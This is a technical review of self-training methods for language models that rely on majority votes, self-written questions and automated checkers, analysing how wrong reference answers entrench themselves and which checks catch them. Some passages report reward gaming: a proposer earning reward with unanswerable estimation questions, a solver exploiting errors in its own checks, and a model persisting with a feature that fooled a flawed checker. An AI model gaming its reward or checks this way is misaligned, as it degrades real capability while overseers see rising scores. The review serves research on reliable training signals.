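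Comparing two models is another way to spot a suspicious key. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) keeps a science problem only if a strong model's pass rate is at least 0.5 higher than a weak model's. A problem that the weak model solves 20% of the time and the strong one 90% probably has a correct key and is worth training on. If the weak model matches the key 30% of the time and the strong one only 5%, the key may well be a mistake that weaker models tend to make. The rule also discards problems that both models find hard, even when their keys are correct.

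For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used an automatic system to write tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, each with a solution and a program to check it. The company kept only the 4,417 tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 3% of the time has a 95% chance of passing this test, so the filter removes impossible tasks without losing many hard ones.

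For its search tasks, DeepSeek-AI had one model use search tools to write questions and reference answers, and several others attempt the questions. Another model with search tools then checked all the answers. DeepSeek-AI kept a question only if the checker confirmed the reference answer and found every attempted answer wrong. In PasoDoble, a question that is never answered correctly is suspect, but here it is valuable because the checker has separately confirmed the reference answer.

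*Sage-Med* (2026), on a medical model, also checked each reference answer against the source annotation or other evidence before using eight responses to estimate the question's difficulty. A model's earlier prediction wasn't enough to establish an answer. PasoDoble and R-Zero can't separate the two steps, because each uses the same responses to judge both how hard a question is and whether its answer can be trusted.

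## What happens when the solver shares the mistake, and what can catch it?

A pass rate can expose a wrong reference answer only if the solver usually answers differently. Suppose a model has to find the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. In 40% of its attempts it fails to discard −2 and answers 1, in 30% it correctly answers 3, and in the rest it gives various other numbers. If the proposer is a copy of this model and works out its own reference answer, it will write 1 more often than 3. The solver's pass rate is 40% with the wrong reference answer and 30% with the right one, so both items look moderately hard. Raising the minimum pass rate to 35% could make matters worse, because the filter would tend to keep the item with the wrong reference answer and drop the one with the right answer.

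### How a shared mistake confirms itself

When the solver shares the mistake, voting picks the same wrong answer. Suppose four of ten rollouts end in the wrong answer, 1, three in the correct answer, 3, and three in other numbers. The vote makes 1 the reference answer, so GRPO gives each of those four rollouts an advantage of +1.22 and each of the other six −0.82, including the three correct ones. The update makes the mistake more common, which widens its margin in the next vote. Once all ten rollouts end in 1, every advantage is zero and the rewards can no longer correct the solver.

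A 1 written by the proposer has the same effect. The pass rate climbs from 40% toward 100%, as it would if the solver were learning to solve a hard problem.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this loop mathematically. They start from a common training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. If a share p of the responses give the winning answer, the best possible share under that objective is

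new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), each vote multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). Whether the answer is correct plays no part in the formula. All other answers shrink in proportion. If the factor is 2, the example develops like this:

| Votes so far | Share answering 1 (wrong) | Share answering 3 (correct) | Chance that eight rollouts include a 3 |
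|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 17% |

The last column matters for any later correction. If a developer supplied the true answer after the fifth vote, five out of six groups would contain no correct rollout to reward.

He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 as long as the winner stays the same and every update makes some progress, so an answer can take over from a very small lead. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so the takeover needs more steps than in the table. To check the theory, they trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On one problem, the winning answer's share rose from 12.70% at the first step to 39.36% at the tenth, 91.11% at the 20th and 99.80% at the 50th. The other three ended above 98%, and the winner never changed.

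The same researchers trained a model on 25 single problems, this time rewarding it for confidence in its own responses. The model's most likely response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in whichever response it had preferred at the start.

### One model in both roles

R-Zero trains two copies of one base model. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which a single network both writes and answers the questions. The single network's labels were 63.4% accurate in the first round and 32.6% in the third, compared with 71.0% and 48.8% for the two copies. The single network's mathematics average peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 45.57 by the third, while the two-copy version was still improving.

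Huang and colleagues suspect that a network becomes overconfident on questions it wrote itself. They may be right, but the comparison supports using two copies more strongly than it supports this explanation. Both copies in the standard version start from the same weights, and in both versions the reference answer comes only from the solver's vote, so using separate copies doesn't make that answer independent of the solver. A single network also receives two kinds of update, which could make it a worse solver. And the two systems wrote different questions, so some of the gap in label accuracy may come from differences in how hard or defective the questions were.

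### Collapse under majority voting

The loop also occurs with fixed sets of human-written questions. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority-vote answers instead of the true answers. At first the model did at least as well as one trained on the true answers. Then its reward kept rising while its benchmark scores fell. For one such run, Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, or roughly one pass through the problems.

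Reward accuracy stayed high in the early stages of *TTRL* because wrong answers differed from one another, but they differ less as the responses converge. When all responses to a question agree, they all earn a reward of 1, so if their shared answer is wrong, every reward is wrong.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Some settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Training collapsed sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the solver's most common answer more reliably, but that doesn't help when the answer is wrong.

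How long a model lasts depends on how often its confident answers are right at the start. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, whereas a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in R-Zero, where larger models declined later. R-Zero also differs in replacing its questions every round, but neither paper tests whether that explains the disagreement.

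Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), in which the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

An average score can also hide the damage. Suppose a solver gets one problem right 60% of the time and a second right 30% of the time, and its most common answer to the second is wrong. After enough votes, it gets the first right every time but never solves the second. Its average has risen from 45% to 50%, even though it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems. Gupta and Joshi found this pattern on a larger scale in their study of the "correct-answer extinction window". Three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

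### Why voting still helps on small sets

Majority voting has also produced large gains, such as the one *TTRL* reported on just 30 AIME problems. To test whether the number of problems matters, He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of their collection. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems under three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

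They think a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a divergence of 0.057 from the original, and the one trained on 512 had moved about twice as far. Another possible reason is that training on a small set nearly stops by itself, because the votes on 32 problems soon become unanimous and unanimous groups produce no update.

A further test used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its responses. After 100 steps, none of the majority-vote answers was correct, yet the model's scores on the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC still improved. Correct labels can't explain those gains, which may come from steadier formatting or from making the model's usual answers more common on other problems, where those answers are often right. Improvement on a small set is therefore weak evidence that the votes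 were accurate.

He and colleagues also report that training can raise a model's accuracy above that of a vote among its original responses. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.90% after training, versus 37.30% for a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained model. But the same table lists 68.10% for the 7-billion-parameter model that reached 40.2% in *TTRL*, so the figures need confirmation.

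### Answers from documents

Giving the proposer information that the solver lacks can break the loop. SPICE does this by showing a passage only to the proposer, although one network plays both roles. Even if the solver would get the distance to the Sun wrong, the passage contains the right figure.

Liu and colleagues tested SPICE on Qwen3-4B-Base with and without its documents, and the model scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without. (Their main results give 44.9 for the full system, and 40.7 is also their score for Absolute Zero, which may be a coincidence.) On these figures, documents account for 3.2 points of an 8.1-point gain. The comparison doesn't show that more accurate answers caused the gain, because documents also bring in new topics. The documents' content clearly mattered, since training on mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores and training on general documents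 alone gave the best scores in other subjects.

The proposer can still make mistakes when it turns the text into a question and answer. In one sample question, an alien moon 3,475 km across orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of our Sun (1,391,000 km across). The solver has to find the distance to the star. The reference answer is 149,600,000 km, which the passage gives as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is close enough, because 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 is about 149.7 million. If the proposer had put the moon at 200,000 km and kept the same answer, that answer would have been wrong even though it came from the document, because the correct distance would have been about 80 million km.

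Documents can supply a fact the model doesn't know, but the model can still use it incorrectly. Models that are weak at reading make more of these mistakes, which may be why PasoDoble's passages lowered the scores of its smallest models.

### Retrieval as a test of the question

*Search Self-play* adds a check on that step. The system starts with an answer from a fixed list, such as a person's name. The proposer looks up facts about the person with a search engine and writes a question that should lead to the name. Before the question enters training, the solver tries to answer it from the proposer's search results, without searching itself. If the solver doesn't give the name, the system discards the question. Otherwise, the solver attempts the question several more times, without those results but with access to the search engine.

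This arrangement distinguishes hard questions from faulty ones. If the solver succeeds with the documents and fails without them, the question is answerable and finding the evidence is the hard part. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's pass rate, which would normally encourage wrong reference answers. Here, though, the proposer can't choose the answer, and a question that doesn't lead to it should fail the check.

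The system also mixes in unrelated documents from other searches. Without them, the solver might pick the most prominent name in the results regardless of the question.

The check can still miss errors, because the network that wrote the question also reads the evidence and can misread a sentence the same way twice. Reaching the reference answer from the documents also doesn't show that it is the only correct one. A question about a doctor who worked in a certain town might fit several people, and the search results may mention only one. The solver could then find another correct name on its own and receive no reward.

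### Running a program

A program's output doesn't depend on the solver's judgment. As He and colleagues point out, a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the model improves. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. *LADDER* (2025), for instance, trains a model to solve integrals, which means finding a function with a given derivative. A program can test a proposed solution numerically at a few points.

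A word problem has to be turned into a program, and the mistake can enter at that step. For example, a question might ask for the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30. If a model writes code to compute √(10² − 2 × 30), the code will return √40 without an error. If the code first looks for the sides, it has to solve t² − 10t + 30 = 0. The discriminant is 100 − 120 = −20, so no real sides exist, and the program can reject the question. Only the second program tests whether the rectangle exists, so a geometric check needs to construct the figure from the stated conditions instead of repeating the solver's formula.

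Tests for generated code have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair faulty test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. Tools that read images can also miscount, and a program that uses a wrong count will compute a wrong answer without an error message.

### Requiring a proof

A formal proof offers stronger assurance. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The solver picks an answer by vote, and a proof must then confirm it. Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training on true answers for three models across nine benchmarks. One of the three averaged 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with true answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

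The translation from ordinary language is the weak point. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the question. If the translator squares both sides of √(x + 6) = x, the formal statement will concern x² = x + 6. The solutions of that equation sum to 1, so Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of the translation and proof pipeline at 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. That precision is far better than most votes on hard questions, and the benchmark results suggest that training could tolerate the remaining errors.

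Proofs also suit some kinds of question better than others. An answer in number theory may be easy to state formally, but a question about a chart or a medical case may have no useful formal version.

### The solver as its own supervisor

*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that takes less compute. It trains models that answer questions about images, and the current solver also acts as the supervisor, under different prompts. The supervisor judges whether a question is answerable from the image and whether the answer that won the vote is correct. The proposer gets a bonus for valid questions, and the solver trains only on items that pass both tests.

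Without the supervisor, the share of items that were both valid and correctly answered fell below 10% late in training. The proposer increasingly asked for rough estimates of quantities from a single picture. These questions split the solver's votes, which earned the proposer a high reward, but they had no verifiable answer.

The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which started at 48.17. The system switched between training the proposer and the solver either every five updates or every 20.

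| Updates | Switch every 5, no supervisor | Switch every 5, supervisor | Switch every 20, no supervisor | Switch every 20, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.43 | 50.64 | 49.58 | 49.81 |
| 40 | 50.42 | 51.65 | 50.32 | 50.80 |
| 60 | 44.85 | 51.71 | 49.96 | 50.80 |

With fast switching, the model with the supervisor finished almost 7 points ahead, because the model without it collapsed. With slow switching, the gap was less than 1 point. So the supervisor mainly prevented a failure that fast switching had made more likely.

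To measure how well the supervisor worked, Xu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, judge the items. The supervisor caught about 90% of the faulty ones, and about 70% of the items it rejected were faulty. If half of 100 items were faulty, the supervisor would remove 45 of those and about 19 sound ones. The remaining 36 would include 5 faulty items, or about 14%.

But the 90% figure combines invalid questions with wrong answers to valid ones. A solver may recognize that nobody can tell a building's weight from a photograph and still repeat a common reasoning error. The judge also comes from the same family of models as the solver, so neither would catch a mistake common to the family, and the measurement would count the item as sound. Strong solvers may be especially hard to supervise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak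 model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Sharing weights matters less when the check uses a different procedure. A solver that forgets to discard −2 may still notice the error if prompted to substitute each solution into the original equation. Counting the divisors of 72 has no such quick check, so a supervisor would probably factor the number again and could repeat the mistake.

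He et al. tested self-checking on Countdown, a number puzzle where finding the right combination takes a search but checking one takes only arithmetic. Reward accuracy dropped at first as the solver exploited errors in its own checks, then recovered after about 200 steps, and the model kept improving. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B rose from above 60% to above 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so even an easy check requires a model that can follow the instructions.

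### Why a weak independent check can beat a strong dependent one

Checking a majority-vote answer adds little if the checker fails on the same questions as the vote. Suppose that 60 of 100 majority-vote answers are right. A strong checker accepts 95% of right answers and normally catches 90% of mistakes, but it is so similar to the solver that it catches only 10% of the mistakes that win votes. A weak checker accepts 70% of right answers and catches 70% of mistakes, regardless of which answer the solver favors.

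| Check | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Strong, shares the solver's mistakes | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| Weak, independent | 42 | 12 | 78% |

The calculation depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, measured on answers that have already won. This ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for the strong checker and 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, for the weak one. A checker's accuracy on randomly chosen mistakes doesn't determine either ratio. The weak checker also rejects 18 right answers, so it suits a system that can easily write new questions.

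Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula, n correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine votes are worth about two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation 64 votes would be worth only 2.2.

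*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an inaccurate checker can still improve training. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its tool-based checker confirmed were correct. Yet training that gave confirmed answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Gupta and Joshi report.

For example, suppose 12 rollouts try to find how many divisors 72 has. Five end in 15, four in the correct answer, 12, and three in three other numbers. The tool confirms one 15, two 12s and all three of the others, so only two of its six confirmations are right. If a confirmed answer counts three times, 15 gets seven votes and 12 gets eight. The four false confirmations did little harm because they were spread across four different answers.

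Using the same tool as a strict filter lowered performance. In the example, a filter would leave two votes for 12 and one for each of four other answers, so losing one vote could change the result. A noisy check is safer as one vote among many than when it alone decides the result. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that judges that decided the rewards themselves left a model worse than before training if their accuracy was 81% or less.

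Some systems try to make the check more independent of the solver without using an outside source. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compare the model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version, or take the reference answer from a copy of the model that changes slowly. They report an average gain of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods and stable training across several setups. Rewording can expose a mistake that depends on a particular phrase, but it probably won't help a model that fails to check the solutions of a squared equation, since the equation stays the same. The slowly changing copy resists new mistakes but keeps the ones it started with. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that such methods in general delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

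### Where a few true labels do the most good

A true label is the most independent check, and a system may need relatively few. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

The difference makes sense because many labels change nothing. If 60% of the votes are already right, 60% of randomly chosen labels only confirm them. A label also does little on a question that the solver never gets right, since every rollout then earns 0. Its immediate value depends on two probabilities:

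chance of a useful correction = chance that the vote is wrong × chance that a correct rollout appears

Suppose the vote is wrong on 80% of a group of questions, and the solver answers each of them correctly in 20% of its attempts. Eight rollouts then include a correct answer about 83% of the time, so roughly two in three labels lead to a useful correction. For questions chosen at random, where the vote is wrong 40% of the time, at most 40% of labels would do so. Labels also work better early in training, before training on the votes has stopped the solver from producing correct answers.

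Timing also matters when a checker has a systematic flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a reliable checker replaced the flawed one at regular intervals. Using the reliable checker every ten steps made the plateau temporary instead of permanent, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker.

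When more human labels are available, the order of training also matters. Huang and colleagues mixed a human-labelled mathematics set into R-Zero's own data. Training on the mixture gave an average score of 51.0 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.6 for the human data alone and 49.9 for R-Zero alone. Training on the self-generated items first and the human-labelled ones afterwards scored 2.35 points higher than the human data alone. The later labels may have corrected some of the mistakes the solver had picked up, although Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

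Errors are hardest to target when all the rollouts make the same mistake, because a system that requests labels only where the votes are divided will never request one for those questions. An outside tool may flag some of these errors, and random spot checks of unanimous answers can estimate how many remain. If 5% of the unanimous answers are wrong, checking 60 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.
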